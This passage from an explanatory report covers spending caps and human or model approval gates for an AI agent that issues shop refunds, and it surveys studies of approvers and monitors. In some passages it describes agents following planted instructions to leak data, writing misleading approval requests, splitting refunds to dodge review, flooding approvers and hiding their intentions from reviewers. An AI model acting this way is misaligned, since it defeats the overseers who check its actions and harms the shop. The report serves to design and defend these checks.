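*Agent libOS* avoids this by charging each use to the process that acts and to all of its ancestors. If refunds followed the same rule, the ten sub-agents could each have a $60 limit while the parent's record capped their combined spending at $180. No money would get stuck, but a sub-agent might be unable to use its allowance because the others had already spent the total. Every refund would also have to update the parent's record. This shared cap seems better for a few refunds an hour, while a fixed allowance suits a sub-agent that must be able to finish its job.

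A small arithmetic error can break either design. *Concordat* (2026), a system for defining what agents may do at each stage of a session, also subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so delegating −$100 would have raised the parent's budget by $100. Version 0.0.4 fixed this, and Schrock's store accepts only positive whole numbers.

### Why separate stores can't share one total

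Suppose the shop runs its gate in two data centers, each with its own database, and the databases exchange records every minute. At 3 p.m. both show $430 spent and $70 left. Order 1004 goes to one and order 1005 to the other, and each database correctly reserves $45 based on its own records. This is the same race as at the start of this section, and a minute later both databases show $520 spent.

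Faster updates would make this rarer but couldn't rule it out, because a store can't count a payment until it receives the update. Schrock therefore allows developers to claim a single total only if every gate that uses the grant reserves from the same store. One of the team's tests shows the overspending with two stores. Software can check that two gates have the same store in their settings, but Schrock notes that it can't prove they connect to the same physical database.

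A shop that has to keep separate data stores can divide the budget in advance, with one $250 grant that only the first data center accepts and another that only the second accepts. Total spending then can't exceed $500. However, if each grant has $35 left, neither can cover a $45 refund, even though the shop has $70 left in total.

Different payment methods cause the same problem as different data centers. If the agent issues card refunds through Stripe and store credit through the shop's own software, a counter at the Stripe gate won't include the credit. Refunds that employees issue on Stripe's website don't pass through the gate either. The shop has to decide whether the $500 limit covers store credit and employee refunds and, if so, make every route reserve from the same record.

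### Four refunds of $45 on one order

A correct total still doesn't show whether the shop should have made the payments. Suppose the agent refunds $45 on order 1001 four times in one afternoon. Each refund is below the shop's $50 threshold for human review, and together they stay within the daily limit and the $240 the customer paid. But the shop has refunded $180 on one order without the review a single $180 refund would have received.

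The payment records look the same whether or not the four refunds are legitimate. All four lamps may have arrived scratched, and the customer may have reported them one by one while unpacking and agreed to keep each for $45 back. Or the customer may have learned that small claims go through immediately, or the agent may have split the amount after the gate held its $180 request.

The shop can apply its review threshold to the order's total instead of to each refund:

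```
order_total = order.refunded + order.reserved + request.amount

if order_total > 500.00  -> refuse
if order_total > 50.00   -> ask a person
```

The refunded total includes payments whose outcome is unknown. The first $45 refund goes through, but the second would bring the total to $90, which is over the limit, so it waits for a manager. If the lamps really are scratched, she can review the whole complaint and approve the remaining $135 at once. The honest customer has to wait, and the shop pays for one review.

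This check needs reservations as well. If the agent sends all four requests at once and the gate only reads the order's history, the history shows $0 refunded for each one and all four go through. The gate has to reserve $45 against both the order and the daily total in the same transaction. If either has less than $45 left, the gate should reserve nothing.

A limit can also cover a customer or a period. The amounts in this table are examples:

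| Limit | What it catches | What it misses | What it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per order | Four $45 refunds on order 1001 | One $45 refund on each of four orders | Honest claims on a large order, where several lamps may break in one delivery |
| $100 per customer in 30 days | Small claims spread over several orders | Claims spread over several accounts | Honest claims from a hotel that buys lamps every week |
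| $500 per day for all refunds | A faulty agent, or fraud across many accounts | A fraud that takes $45 a day for a month | Honest claims from unrelated customers after a bad batch of lamps |

The payment service's own ceiling, $240 on order 1001, is much too high to serve as the order limit for refunds without review.

The agent should probably ask a person when a refund would exceed the order or customer limit. A hotel with five broken lamps has done nothing wrong, and a manager can see that from its order history. The daily total works better as a hard stop, because it limits the loss when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong. After a bad batch of lamps, the stop will delay some valid refunds, but a manager who sees the cause can raise the limit for the day.

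If a $500 daily limit resets at midnight, a faulty agent can refund $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 at 12:01 a.m., so the shop can lose $1,000 in two minutes. A limit over the previous 24 hours would prevent this. The shop would then need the time of every refund and reservation to know when each one stops counting toward the limit.

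## How well do approvers judge what they are shown?

An approval gate stops a wrong refund only if the approver refuses it. The manager therefore has to see the exact refund the gate will release, understand its consequences, have time to check it and be free to say no. If any of these is missing, every check in the previous sections can succeed and the shop can still pay $180 it didn't owe.

### Two requests for the same refund

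Suppose the customer's message about order 1001 included a forged warehouse note. If the agent writes the approval request, the manager might read this:

```
Refund needed on order 1001

Three lamps arrived broken and the warehouse has confirmed
the damage. The refund is $180. This is a routine case, and
the customer is waiting.
```

The shop's own code can instead build the request from the held tool call and the shop's records:

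```
Refund $180.00 (USD) on order 1001

Goes to:             card_3f7, the card that paid
Customer paid:       $240.00 for 4 lamps
Refunded so far:     $0.00
Replacements sent:   none
Warehouse report:    none on file
Photographs:         3, from the customer  [open]
Reversible:          usually not, once paid
Approval rule:       refunds above $50

Written by the agent, not verified:
"Three lamps arrived broken and the warehouse has
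confirmed the damage..."
```

The first version gives the manager nothing to compare the claim with, and its last sentence hurries her. The second shows that the warehouse has filed no report, which contradicts the agent. She may still approve after opening the photographs, but she knows that they are the only evidence for the claim. The line about reversibility follows *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, which suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

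In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues found that 15 language models acting as approvers refused 30% of altered requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a trusted display. The comparison did not test human approvers. With the trusted display, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used placeholder text. The approval channel must also prevent the agent from answering a request or changing what the approver reads.

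Many products show much less than the second version. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and that some ask only "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code that script contains. The reports don't show how often such prompts cause trouble, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

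### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

An accurate display of one action can still mislead an approver if the harm comes from several actions together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and writes raw invoice rows to a file named report.csv. It then requests approval to send the file to the auditor. The user allows this tool and this recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

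The shop could have the same problem if its agent is allowed to correct a customer's email address and send store credit to the address on file. Suppose a stranger persuades the agent to change the address to the stranger's own. A manager who later approves "$180 store credit to the customer on order 1001" sends the credit to the stranger.

Hossain and colleagues' approval display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, relies on a recorder that logs each tool call with its arguments and effects, without using the agent's own account. A tracker also records the sources of each file. If the agent reads the raw rows and then writes a new file, the tracker lists the rows among that file's sources, even though the agent may not have copied them.

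The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, with the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval below it. Directly above the buttons is a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving the transfer would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this statement. It is up to the reviewer to judge whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

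To test the display, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's restriction.

| Interface | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
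| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so the last two rows compare only how each interface arranges them. After adjustment, the share of forbidden requests that volunteers approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the arrangement may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each interface.

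The volunteers' catch rate in the threshold formula rose from 0.45 with the short description to 0.76 with the ledger. With the ledger, the median decision also took twice as long, and the volunteers refused more harmless requests. A shop's manager would probably do worse, because half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were forbidden. Hossain and colleagues expect inattention to become the main risk when violations are rare.

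The ledger also depends on the monitor that supplies its statements. In a separate test, the monitor identified 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When it could block actions without a human reviewer, forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The monitor identified 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a full record, but only 51 when some events were missing.

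A reviewer who reads a confident but wrong statement may trust it and stop checking, which would make the ledger worse than a plain log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk but haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong statement. Their partial answer is to link every statement to its evidence and show missing evidence as missing. They also suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and letting code block clear violations.

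### What happens after many prompts

People pay less attention to signals that they see often and that rarely matter. This habituation affected security prompts long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android permissions, which found that few users read or understood the permission screens when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, people accepted consent dialogs by habit if the dialogs resembled familiar ones. More encouragingly, a 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

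Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without checking it. It can affect even an approver who reads every request carefully, if the request includes a recommendation. In one of the 2026 experiments that Hossain and colleagues cite, an interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also raised their false confidence.

The largest test of approvers comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, which had 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

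Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such prompts with a model. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A manager responsible for the shop's money may do much better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session is a comparison between different people. Still, practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

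A lower catch rate raises the threshold above which refunds are worth reviewing. The earlier example had a $2 review, one wrong request in twenty and a catch rate of 0.8, which gave a threshold of $50. If the catch rate falls to 0.4, the threshold becomes 2 / (0.05 × 0.4), or $100. Reviewing a $180 refund then prevents an average loss of $3.60 instead of $7.20. A worried shop might lower its threshold to $20, but this would send the manager more requests, which could reduce her catch rate further.

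The $2 figure is also based on four minutes per review, or 15 reviews an hour. If the agent sends 30 requests an hour to one manager, either the queue grows or she spends two minutes on each. The shop should decide how many requests a reviewer can handle before it chooses a threshold.

Even a manager with enough time may not feel free to refuse. She may have to explain each refusal to an angry customer, or her boss may judge her by how quickly she clears the queue. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers faced neither pressure, so their results don't show how these pressures affect decisions. The shop can at least make refusing as easy as approving by adding a "not enough evidence" button that returns the request to the agent.

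### Acceptance is not error

Companies find it easier to count approvals than mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August announcement gives 97%. Anthropic provides no sample size for either figure. The rates also don't show how many approvals were wrong, since a reviewer who made no mistakes would still accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

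The table applies this to 1,000 refund requests and assumes that reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the correct ones.

| Wrong requests | Catch rate | Total approved | Wrong requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 941 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 961 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.136 | 974 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 972 | 2 |

The last two reviewers have almost the same acceptance rate, but one approves 43 wrong refunds and the other approves 2. Halving the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the acceptance rate by only two percentage points, so a shop that tracked only acceptance would hardly notice the change.

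Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They are evidently willing to say no in some situations. Plans may contain more to object to, and rejecting one leads to a better plan instead of a stalled task.

Some users stop reviewing, which in effect gives the agent a standing grant with no cap. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports and attributes it to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

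### A model as the approver

An automated approver doesn't get tired, and the makers of coding agents now use one by default or offer it as an option. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. OpenAI offers a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that the agent keeps the same sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network), but a second agent replaces the user in reviewing requests to act outside it.

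*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without a review, leaving 720 requests that people would have faced under manual approval. A reviewer model approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

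In Claude Code, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing them within the project. A model called the classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Both companies have measured their approvers' errors:

| Approver | Test cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
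| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorization | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's authorization | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks with planted instructions | Missed 0.7% |

Each company tested its own product on its own cases, so the table doesn't show which product is better. The 17% is the most realistic figure for missed actions, but it comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. That shows how rarely the model interrupts people, but users may have approved some of those requests carelessly.

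Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. To keep the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Including the agent's own messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far.

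A shop can't copy this arrangement directly. The user of a coding agent usually has authority over the project, but in a support chat the user is the customer, whose request for a refund doesn't authorize one. The shop's automated approver should rely on the refund policy and the order record, and treat the customer's messages as claims.

The strongest evidence for automated approval is Anthropic's study with the paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its rate didn't change with session length. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work, and because a model graded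 the harm.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products with planted instructions at Anthropic's request. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is better evidence of what a reviewer model can add. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

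The main argument against automated approval is that an attacker can deceive the approver as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since the model's request may look harmless. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

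For the $180 refund, a model could compare the amount with the photographs and flag a mismatch before the manager reviews it. The model should be able to refuse the refund or pass it to the manager, but not release it. Unlike the manager, who can call the warehouse, the model has only the records it receives.

### Fewer requests, second reviewers and planted errors

Reducing the number of requests doesn't automatically fix inattention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day's errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond its task.

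| Who decides | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task that went through |
|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model, which passes some actions to the person | 10.0 | 46% |
| Rules the person set in advance | 10.9 | 60% |

The model had passed all seven of these actions on to people, who still approved nearly half of them. Those who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions that reached them. The difference between setting rules and deciding on every action was statistically reliable, but the difference between rules and the model wasn't after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

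Fewer requests may still help in some cases, despite Yan's results. Eighteen actions are too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, and people may have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84% of each group approved. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group that set rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The study still suggests that the shop should settle some requests in advance, with a refusal or a capped grant, but shouldn't expect the manager to judge the rest better just because there are fewer.

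The shop can also combine related decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. For order 1001, the manager could review one proposal for a $120 refund and a replacement lamp. If the requests came separately, the manager might not notice that the customer was getting both.

A limit on pending requests protects the manager from an agent that keeps asking until she gives in. The gate can hold further requests on an order that already has one open, merge duplicates, and stop accepting requests after several refusals. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that flooded the approver with requests always succeeded without such limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so the exact figures matter less than the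 conclusion that limits reduce the agent's chances without eliminating them.

A second reviewer helps only if that person catches different errors. If two managers each catch 40% of wrong refunds independently, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%. On a $180 refund, the extra 24 percentage points prevent an average loss of $2.16, slightly more than the $2 cost of the second review. If both managers read the same misleading request, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the second review will cost more than it saves.

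In Anthropic's data, auto mode contributed far more than the human testers did. The testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused only 6 that it allowed. The catch rate was 13.6% for human review alone and 89.0% for auto mode alone, and would have been 89.6% for the two combined. For refunds, a warehouse employee who inspects the returned lamps adds more than another manager who reads the same screen.

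None of these remedies measures how well the shop's own reviewers perform. The shop can measure this by planting requests it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. The gate must mark these requests and never pay them, even if a reviewer approves them.

A few planted requests won't be enough. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the arithmetic for the related question of when an agent's clean record justifies less review. If N independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate ε that they fail to rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

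(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05.

After ten approvals with no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's error rate is still 25.9%. Those approvals also show only how the agent performs under review, and the shop needs to know how it performs without review. Since repeated approvals may reflect the approver's habit, the shop shouldn't automatically turn them into a standing grant.

The same formula applies to a reviewer's misses. To show that a manager misses at most 20% of wrong refunds, the shop would need her to catch all 14 of 14 planted requests. But a manager who misses only 10% would fail this test about three times in four. A larger sample gives a fairer estimate. If she catches 80 of 100, her true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. At $2 per review, those 100 cases cost $200, and the shop can spread them over several months.

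The planted requests have to resemble the mistakes the shop expects, such as a $180 claim with photographs of only two broken lamps. A request for $18,000 would be too easy to catch, so the result would overstate how well the manager judges ordinary refunds.
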